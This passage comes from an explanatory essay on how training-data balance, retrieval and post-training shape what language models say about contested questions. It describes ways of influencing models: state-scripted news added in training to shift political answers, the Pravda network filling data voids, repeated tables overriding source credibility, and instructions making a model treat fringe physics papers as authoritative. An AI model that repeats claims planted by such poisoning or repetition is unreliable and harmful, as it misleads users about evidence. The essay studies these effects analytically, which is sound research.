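Raw counts still affect whether a model learns something at all. In the other half of their study, Jia and colleagues tested models on medical abbreviations and found that accuracy rose with the estimated number of documents in which the abbreviation had the intended meaning, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Writers rarely disagree about what an abbreviation means, so the main obstacle is too few examples. With a disputed claim, the model has to learn both sides and also favour one of them.

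However, the evidence that supporting share predicts the answers is weak. Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for denial, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support, then added the scores for the two questions about each claim. These totals had a correlation of 0.28 with supporting share and −0.20 with the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers do not describe either correlation as strong.

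They also split the claims into halves by supporting share. OLMo's average score was 0.33 for the half with lower shares and 0.67 for the half with higher shares. With six claims in each half, the totals are two and four points, so one answer changing from denial to support would account for the whole difference. Alpaca's averages differed more, at 0.5 and 1.5. When the researchers split the claims by the number of supporting documents instead, OLMo scored the same on both halves, and Alpaca more strongly supported the claims with *fewer* supporting documents.

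A correlation could also arise even if the model did not learn the claim from the counted documents. For medical abbreviations, counts in a model's own corpus predicted its accuracy no better than counts in other corpora, because the corpora draw on similar web text and their counts are correlated. Claims with a high supporting share may also be more plausible. The claim that magnets help arthritis sounds less absurd than the claim that vaccines contain microchips, which may explain both why people write in its favour and why a model accepts it.

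### Proportional copying or a majority rule?

If 30% of the relevant text supports a claim, a model that copied its text in proportion would endorse the claim in 30% of its answers, while one that always took the majority side would never endorse it. For OLMo Instruct, Alpaca and Flan-T5, given the shares in the corresponding corpora, proportional copying predicts about 12 endorsements in one round of questions and the majority rule predicts about 10. Those predictions cover three models, but all four general models together produced only about five endorsements, counting one answer per model to each direct question.

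So both rules predict too many endorsements, and their totals are too close to tell them apart. The specific claims that the models failed to deny are more informative. According to Jia and colleagues, none of the three models denied the claims about fluoride or magnets, the two with the highest shares across the corpora. They don't say which form of the question this refers to. If it was the direct form, these two claims produced six of the roughly seven direct answers that weren't denials. That would look much more like a majority rule than proportional copying, although Gerson therapy, which has a slight majority in both Dolma and RedPajama, doesn't stand out in the same way.

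The questions that presupposed a claim fit neither rule. About 31% of those answers supported the claim, which is close to the average share of supporting documents, but the two shares don't match for individual claims. When asked how vaccines contain microchips, Flan-T5 gave a technical-sounding explanation, even though C4 has an estimated one document in favour. Alpaca hinted that chelation might work against cancer, though the sample from RedPajama contained no supporting documents. A model can apparently invent an explanation for a claim that almost no documents in its corpus support.

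One possible explanation, based on the formula for different prompts, is that the relevant share of text is high for one question and low for the other. People who write "How does X cause Y?" usually accept that it does, whereas "Is there any evidence that" often introduces a fact-check. Another is that the models were trained to follow instructions, which may have taught them to go along with the user. Nobody has counted the documents separately for each kind of question, so we can't separate the two explanations using this study.

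If we treat the expert share as zero, the average answers imply a λ of about a third for direct questions and about 1 for the others. Those values come from models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, most of them from 2022 to 2024, and from one person's ratings, so they don't estimate λ for the assistants of 2026.

### Which groups get which diseases?

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in text with how models associate them and with how common the diseases are in each group. Researchers can count actual cases of a disease, much as they can count specialists. The text was The Pile, a public corpus, and the main models were from Pythia and Mamba, two families trained only on that corpus. The models therefore could not have learned from text nobody counted, as they may have in most such comparisons.

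The researchers counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. To find a model's associations, they measured the probability it assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", averaged the results over ten wordings, and ranked the groups. Comparable official figures on real prevalence existed for only 15 of the diseases.

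Kendall's τ compares two rankings by taking the fraction of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the fraction they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For both race and gender, τ between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually agreed better with the counts from The Pile, especially on gender.

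But the models' answers didn't match the counts closely. White people were mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, yet the models frequently ranked Black people first, and overall agreement on the top racial group was poor. Indigenous people came second to last in the text for 86 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost all of them. On gender, larger models generally followed the text less closely than smaller ones. Agreement was no better for diseases that appeared more often in the corpus. These results count against the strong hypothesis even in models whose whole corpus is known, although some of the mismatch may come from the measurements.

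Keyword counts for "white" include mentions of "white blood cells" as well as white people. Chen and colleagues considered software that could tell these apart, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size. A more serious problem is that their prevalence figures are rates within each group, while a sentence about who patients "usually" are depends on total numbers of patients. If a disease affects 10% of a group of 200 million people and 20% of a group of 3 million, the larger group has 20 million patients and the smaller one 600,000. If a model correctly associates most patients with the larger group, its answers will not match a ranking by rate. This could explain some of the failure on race, but not the failure on gender, because there are about as many men as women.

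The researchers also tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models, with and without post-training. No model's τ against real prevalence exceeded 0.35, and the median was −0.05. They did not ask any model to state prevalence figures, so a model might still have been able to give the correct figures even though its associations did not match them. Similarly, a model may be able to recite a survey of specialists but not use it when describing expert opinion.

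### Chinese state media in a training corpus

Both of these studies compare existing text with existing answers, so something else could explain any agreement between the text and the answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, added an experiment that changes the text. They measured how favourably models describe governments, not how accurately models portray expert opinion. For most of their questions, no survey of specialists gives an expert share, so we can't calculate λ. Their work is relevant because it tests whether an organised source can change a model's answers by producing a large volume of text.

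The researchers first collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents with similar wording. They counted a document as a match if its five-word sequences had a similarity of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, to those of an official article. People who read the matched pairs generally suspected copying.

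About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate was much higher for political subjects, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the institution or leader mentioned. The share for the whole corpus therefore greatly understates how common this text is in the training data on the relevant questions.

The researchers note that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares copied wording, wherever it appears, with pages on a single website. When they also searched for copied Wikipedia text, which makes the comparison fairer, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

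Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other websites had repeated the rest, so the multiplier m in the formula for text volume is large. State outlets also often publish without a paywall, which raises c. Censorship reduces the other side of the ratio by removing critical documents before any crawler can find them.

A match in CulturaX doesn't prove that a commercial developer used the same text, so Waight and colleagues gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. The official wording was therefore probably in their training data.

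### Adding text and measuring the change

For the experiment, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained government-scripted news. The second contained news from state-controlled media that the government had not scripted, matched to the first for topic, year and length. The third was a random selection of other web pages from CulturaX. Every version then received the same post-training on English instructions.

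Each version of the model answered 144 political questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. It chose the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That was the smallest number of articles tested, so fewer might have been enough.

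All three sets made the answers more favourable, including the ordinary web pages, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text. The scripted news had the strongest effect. The other news covered similar events, so the scripted news probably had a stronger effect because of how it presented them. After 64,000 articles, the model trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling the country a democracy, while the original model and the one trained on web pages both answered that it was an autocracy. The effect also spread to Japanese and, more weakly, to Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

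This is causal evidence, because the versions differed only in their training text. It shows that documents can change a model's portrayal of a political subject, and that the change can survive at least some post-training. It doesn't show how much the 3.1 million documents in CulturaX change a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles in one block near the end of its training, and recent text tends to influence a model more. In an ordinary corpus, the same articles are mixed with much other material, some of it critical.

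We also can't tell from the experiment whether count or share matters more, because adding only one side's documents raises both. To separate them, some versions would need added articles from both sides in proportion, so that the count grew while the share stayed fixed. Krestnikov's training on contradictory solutions varied the share directly, but in mathematics. And a win rate doesn't measure the size of a change, since a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

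### Commercial models in different languages

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked the same models political questions in Chinese and in English. Text in a given language should influence answers in that language most. The researchers translated the answers so that the nine research assistants rating them couldn't tell the original language. The raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive in Chinese.

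With a language model as the judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for its larger Claude Opus. The more capable model in each pair had the wider gap between languages, whereas on TruthfulQA more capable models eventually improved. Real questions from Chinese-speaking users produced the same pattern.

The researchers then extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They asked nearly 5,000 questions in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with each country's press freedom score. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly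 more critical.

These audits are correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Their citizens may sincerely write more warmly about their governments, or developers may have done less post-training in their languages. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which compares Chinese models with foreign ones, points out that Chinese training data also reflects social norms and literary traditions unrelated to politics. Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in each local language and did not find the pattern there, so a general tendency to praise governments in certain languages can't explain it. They accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains all the results together.

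Waight and colleagues' published audits used models that the companies had largely retired by the time the article appeared, so they reran the analyses on newer models for a companion website. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, they report that the findings held. In one rerun, they asked GPT-5.5, then the newest ChatGPT model, about 38 countries and again found more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. Although the original team ran this replication, it makes it unlikely that the pattern was limited to older models.

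Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training data. In a smaller test on public health advice, they examined 41 vaccination schedules used in more than 59 countries. The results strongly suggested that health authorities, like governments, can shape answers in this way. Vaccination advice is closer to expert opinion than the political questions are. Specialists in different countries can recommend different schedules for good reasons, but a model that repeats the official text in each language may lead every user to think there is only one expert view.

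## How does retrieval shift the balance?

The scripted news articles changed a model's answers through training, but retrieval can change an answer without further training because the fetched pages have their own proportion of text supporting each side.

### From a question to five pages

In retrieval, the system usually turns the question into one or more search queries, a search engine ranks the matching pages, and the system keeps a few of the highest-ranked pages or passages. The model then writes an answer, and if the pages conflict it has to favour one side or report the disagreement.

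Suppose the web represents the specialists on a question in proportion to their numbers, so that B has 5% of the specialists and 50 of the 1,000 pages. A user who has just read a blog by one of B's supporters searches for a phrase that the blogger coined. The phrase appears on 40 of B's pages and 10 of A's, so B has 80% of the matching pages. If the five highest-ranked pages have the same mix, four of them support B.

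Retrieval can also correct for a misleading balance of web text. In the original 95-to-5 example, B had 200 of the 390 pages. Suppose a user asks what surveys of specialists have found, and only 12 of A's pages and one of B's discuss such surveys. The top five retrieved pages could easily all support A.

| Search | B's share of specialists | B's share of the web | B's share of matching pages | B's share of the five kept |
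| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a phrase coined by B's supporters | 5% | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Asks about surveys of specialists | 5% | 51% | 8% | 0% |

Five retrieved pages can't show a 5% minority in proportion, because each page is 20% of the total. If the system drew them at random from the web with 1,000 pages, there would be a 77% chance that none supported B. Otherwise, B would have at least 20% of the pages. A single page that reports a survey avoids this problem because it can state the 5% directly.

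Different assistants can also retrieve different pages for the same question. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports that Claude uses Brave's search engine, Gemini uses Google's index, and OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google. Blocking by websites affects retrieval as well as training. FDD cites an estimate by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites stop AI systems from fetching their pages to answer questions.

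What the model learned in training still counts. If B₀ is the support a model would give view B without searching, and T_r is B's share of the retrieved pages, a rough approximation of its portrayed balance is

(1 − w)B₀ + wT_r

where w is the influence of the pages. A model that would give B 10% without searching would give it 45% after the first search in the table, if w were 0.5. In practice w is not constant. Schuster and colleagues cite research in which models favoured passages that were more relevant to the question, that agreed with what the models had learned in training, or that contained frequently repeated information.

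### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues tested how models settle a conflict when the input names the source of each claim. They invented 373 people, organisations, buildings and other entities, and created 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. A model saw both tables and had to choose between the two answers. Because the entities were invented, the model could not have learned the answer in training.

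The researchers then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and measured

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | same tables without sources)

If attributing table A to a newspaper and table B to a private individual raises the probability of A's answer from 50% to 62%, the preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table would not look like a preference for its source.

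All 13 open models in the test gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked as having none. Eleven preferred governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. Higher circulation or more followers also helped a source. An academic title helped only slightly in most models.

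This ranking broke down when the weaker source appeared more than once. Schuster and colleagues paired one government table with a conflicting claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways.

| Social media claim | Average change in source preference |
| --- | --- |
| Two separate tables from two users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

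With one table naming both users, the models still preferred the government. With two tables, they all switched to social media, even when both tables came from the same user. The models responded far more to seeing the text again than to learning that another person agreed with it, although a repeated copy adds no evidence and a second user adds some, at least if the two didn't copy each other. If this carries over to web pages, three sites that repost one blog article could outweigh a health agency's single page.

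Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore their original ranking. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific purpose. They trained a copy of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, to minimise

0.2 × D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(original, no repeat ‖ copy, repeat)

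where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of answer probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The researchers trained the copy on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on governments and social media users, with a prompt that also asked it to consider credibility.

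When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, repetition moved the original model by 45.9 points and the trained copy by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The trained copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. When governments conflicted with social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The preference for governments rose from 3.4 points, about a tenth of the original effect of repetition, to 9.1.

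The remedy has only been shown to work on one small model in an artificial task. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have solved the problem in their setting. On the web, deleting duplicates would have the same limits as deduplicating a training corpus. The conflicts were all in English and between equally plausible details, and the models could not reason in writing before they answered.

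The forced choice is a bigger limitation for studying portrayed balance, because an answer of A or B can't show that the sources disagree. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose a side most of the time, although nothing in the input could settle the matter. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave the new option a probability of 0.2%. A version of Qwen2.5 of the same size gave it 59% when the tables had no sources and 46% when they did. Eleven of the 13 models kept the same ranking of sources.

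### Credentials and style

Schuster and colleagues studied how the source of a piece of evidence affects its influence on models' answers. They contrast this with work by Wan and colleagues (2024) on the influence of a text's relevance and style. Both the source and these features of the text matter for contested questions, since a dissenter's page may match a user's wording better than a textbook does, whatever the dissenter's qualifications.

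Professional credentials had a much larger effect in *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) than academic titles did in the tests with tables. The researchers gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one line stating which answer a particular person thought was correct. On one set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% correctly without that line. Its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did. It rose by 38.1 points when the physician endorsed the correct answer.

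The difference between the two studies makes sense because a doctor probably knows more than a student about a medical question, while a professor has no special knowledge of an invented person's birthday. Deferring to the doctor would often be reasonable, but a doctor with contrarian views would benefit just as much. One doctor's endorsement also doesn't show how many other doctors disagree. Mammen and colleagues took their results directly from the probabilities of the answer options, so models that write out their reasoning first might be harder to mislead.

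### When every relevant page is unreliable

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore pages that a careful reader would discard. They had a model write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy tracts. In one pair, the encyclopaedia gives a fictional institute a budget of $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

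The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets one untrustworthy document and a question that the document answers, and it should decline to answer. In the second, it gets a reliable and an unreliable document that conflict, and it should follow the reliable one. In the third, it must write a factual summary without using anything from the unreliable document. The input also contains irrelevant pages as padding, and the prompt includes a warning to disregard untrustworthy sources.

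Models did much better when they had a reliable document to compare with the unreliable one. With only the unreliable document, every model was wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the document's contents in nearly every answer. All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked, but they did not apply that distinction in their answers. Models that reason in writing did better on all three tasks, but larger versions of Gemma and Llama were not clearly better than smaller ones.

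Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested models on 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and added an invented detail to both. The models made more mistakes on these pairs, possibly because the two articles sounded more alike than an encyclopaedia and a fan fiction story do. An unreliable site that writes like a news agency may therefore be more of a problem than an obviously unreliable one. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

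### Ten fringe physics papers

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, deliberately removed the reliable alternative. They set up two customised versions of ChatGPT, both using GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, with internet access turned off. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a repository for physics and other work outside the mainstream. One set covered gravitational waves and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetism and that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from theory. They instructed both versions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream research.

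Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the customised version scored between 0 and 2. The customised version wrote that detectors had recorded real signals but that these were not ripples in spacetime. On the fine-structure constant, it wrote that "across the literature", which here meant ten papers, the number follows from a deeper law, and it listed explanations based on sphere packing, knots and the golden ratio.

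This is an extreme case of a few pages standing in for a field, but the instructions probably caused much of the effect, since they told the model to set w close to 1. Collins and colleagues report no comparison in which the model had the same papers without those instructions, so we can't tell how far the papers alone would have moved it. They call the work a demonstration, and the two physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions.

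Collins and Thorne (2026) also think that ordinary models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream science dominates online writing about them. The high scores of ordinary ChatGPT fit that view, though they don't test it. Retrieval can undo this advantage by supplying a small, unrepresentative set of papers. Physicists have other ways of deciding what to ignore. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* uses a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave scientists explained why they disregarded a fringe paper. They relied heavily on tacit knowledge built up in conversation, and a search engine can't retrieve unrecorded conversations.

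### Data voids

A *data void* is a query for which few reliable pages exist. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it also applies to assistants that rely on them. If A's supporters have written nothing that matches a query, a single matching page that supports B will make up all of the retrieved text. If 50 reliable pages also matched, B's share would be very small.

Voids often form unintentionally. Specialists rarely refute a claim they have never heard of, and newspapers don't report that something didn't happen in a small town. Some true information also gets little coverage. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), an assessment of six leading models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), points out that American election procedures differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. ISD's earlier research found that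 hostile actors could influence chatbots on subjects with little authoritative information.

When the web has no reliable page on a topic, publishing one can quickly improve chatbots' answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial of AI chatbots. Most of the chatbots it asked said that an AI-generated image of an aircraft cabin window was real. Some gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others were still wrong.

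### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, reports that a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 sites in February 2024, and that later investigators estimated it published over 3.6 million articles that year.

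Several groups think the network is mainly meant to influence AI systems. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded this in February 2025. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, came to the same view after analysing the German edition, which has published over 800,000 articles since 2023. The evidence for this aim is mostly indirect. The sites publish far more than people are likely to read, which could be because the articles are meant for machines or because a contractor is paid by the article.

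In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had not separated answers that endorsed a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They ran their own audit in April 2025, putting 13 questions to four chatbots from computers in Manchester and Bern. They asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, which produced 416 answers.

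Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links are another possible sign of influence, and 34 answers linked to a Pravda site. Fourteen of these answers were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None were to the three questions about widely debunked claims. Linking to a site is a different problem from agreeing with it, since almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most likely to support a false claim.

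Four of the 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the site's story as one side of "conflicting reports". This is false balance in the sense used for newspapers, and an audit that counts only endorsements would miss it.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the links better than deliberate manipulation does, but the two explanations are compatible because an organised network may be the only publisher in a void. Riddle's *Informational policy* makes a similar point in comparing the two audits, which is that propaganda is especially effective where reliable information is missing. A network that publishes millions of articles has to compete with reliable reporting on well-covered subjects, but some of its articles will cover subjects that nobody else has written about. Producing more text then helps the network mainly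 by reaching more voids, not by outweighing reliable pages on any one question.

The results of later audits also vary with the choice of questions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) covers a report by the British think tank Demos, which tested five models on 50 narratives from a sanctioned Russian organisation. The results in the table come from *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*, published by the Latvian news site Lasi.lv. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover.

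| Audit | Questions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Mix of narrow and widely debunked claims | 5% supported a claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Narratives from one sanctioned organisation | 16.6% could help spread the content; 52% rejected the claims |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids | About 70% repeated a claim |

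GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48%, or about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. These rates are still high, but the questions were selected because good sources were missing, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get such answers. The Demos figures have a different weakness, since at least two of the models were small. OpenAI said the model tested was no longer in use and had never been part of the public version of ChatGPT.

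GDI also shows how much answers to the same question can vary in a data void. It asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. The answers ranged from reporting no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

Tests on less obscure subjects have been more reassuring. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". In NDR's test, reported in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of 30 queries.

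Blocking known sites doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included one of them fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13, though the sample was too small to show an effect. Other pages may have carried the same claim. Full Fact's articles also seem to have supplied good pages, which blocking bad ones doesn't do.

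### From search results to training data

An assistant can drop a site from its search results at any time, but removing what a model learned from that site is much harder. *Pravda in the pipeline*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The lab expects this growth to skew future models on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy.

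That is possible, but a page in an archive may not end up in a model's training data. Each release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a narrow subject could be far higher. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned their content because it used Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

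DFRLab could test older propaganda. When it gave the model the opening of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab failed to recover text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers can also filter such material, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes how its team removed Pravda sites from the training data.

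### What do AI search tools cite?

FDD counted citations instead of false claims in its audit. In October and November 2025, it asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, and ended every prompt with a request for sources. In 57% of the answers, the models cited media that FDD classifies as state-aligned.

That percentage depends heavily on FDD's decision to list Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government mostly funds, alongside the Pravda network and China Daily. FDD says the models cited Al Jazeera 52% of the time. If this is also a share of answers, only about 5% of answers cited another outlet on the list without citing Al Jazeera. Someone who considered Al Jazeera an ordinary news organisation would get a very different percentage from the same data.

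The narrower results are harder to dismiss. Pravda and TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures, although none of the first 100 Google results for the same question came from Pravda. A question's wording also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Answers to questions phrased in Israel's favour still cited Al Jazeera 65% of the time, compared with 70% for neutral questions about Gaza.

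A citation shows that the system pointed the user to a page, but not that the answer reflects the page's view. FDD itself notes that answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite. Conversely, GDI found that Claude sometimes used search results without citing them, so counting links would have missed some of the pages behind its answers.

Wikipedia was the most cited source, appearing for 80% of FDD's questions. Its rules require editors to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so a Wikipedia article can convey the balance of a field in a way that one newspaper story usually can't. But the same pressures can affect Wikipedia too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites.

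### Does search bring answers nearer to specialists' views?

These audits record whether a model repeats certain claims, mostly ones that are false or have no good evidence. None of them measures how far an answer is from the results of a survey of specialists. A direct test would ask the same model questions with known expert shares, once with search and once without, and check which portrayed balance was closer to E.

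The nearest comparison is with professional fact-checkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled, but giving them selected evidence could help. That evidence was chosen for its quality, which an open web search doesn't guarantee.

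When specialists disagree on a question, search is most likely to help if a survey or a careful review exists and ranks highly for the user's wording. If the search returns five confident opinion pieces, the assistant may do worse than it would from memory.

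## How does post-training shift the balance?

Post-training changes how likely a model is to give each possible answer, so even an assistant that answers from memory doesn't answer as its base model would. Developers use example answers, ratings by people or other models, and written rules that guide both the examples and the ratings. None of these methods requires anyone to find out how many specialists hold a view.

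People who write example answers about diet rely on their own understanding of the research. Raters reward the answer they find more accurate or helpful, and that judgment depends on what they already believe and how long they spend checking. The best-known written rules for how a company wants its models to behave are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data. OpenAI describes its document as partly a target for training and evaluation, and does not claim that its models already behave that way.

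OpenAI has also asked members of the public, about a third of them living in the United States, what they think of such rules. Participants reviewed answers to questions where the ideal behaviour may be subjective, and OpenAI compared their reasoning with that of an automated ranker based on the Model Spec. The exercise can show whether people find the rules fair, but not whether an answer about the minimum wage matches what economists think.

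Using a model to grade answers doesn't solve this either, because the grader has a training corpus too. If it must judge which of two answers better reflects expert opinion and hasn't learned the results of a survey of experts, it may favour the view that its own corpus supported more often. The share of text supporting each view can then affect the assistant twice, through its own training corpus and through the grader's.

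### How ratings change the probabilities

As Wagner and Abend explain, a reward applies to a single answer, not a distribution of answers. A model would therefore get the most reward by always giving the highest-rated answer. The penalty for moving away from the earlier model keeps it from going that far.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, one for view A and one for view B. It starts with a probability q₀ of answering B, and training changes this to q. The answers earn rewards r_A and r_B, and β is the weight of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

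q r_B + (1 − q) r_A − β[q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) × exp((r_B − r_A)/β)

Rewards usually come from comparisons between answers. If raters prefer answer A to answer B in a fraction p of comparisons, a common method sets the difference in rewards, r_A − r_B, to log(p/(1 − p)). Training then multiplies the odds of answering B rather than A by ((1 − p)/p) raised to the power 1/β.

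In the 95-to-5 example, B had 41% of the text after the rebuttals, so let q₀ be 41%.

| Comparisons in which raters prefer A | Final probability of B, β = 0.5 | Final probability of B, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
| 60% | 24% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 40% | 61% | 98% |

The calculation doesn't use the fact that 5% of specialists hold B. With a weak penalty, a 60–40 preference among raters is enough to make the model almost always give the response they favor. Real training usually stops before this optimum, and developers scale their rewards differently, so the figures only illustrate the direction and possible size of the effect.

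### Correcting popular falsehoods

Post-training works best in the case shown in the top row of the table, where raters know that a popular claim is false. Training can then almost eliminate the claim from the model's answers, even when much of the corpus supports it. This probably explains much of the advantage that post-trained models have over base models on TruthfulQA.

Written rules can work in the same direction. OpenAI wants the assistant to answer factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", by relying on evidence from reliable sources and emphasising the positions with the strongest scientific support. Raters who followed this rule would mark down any answer that called the Earth flat.

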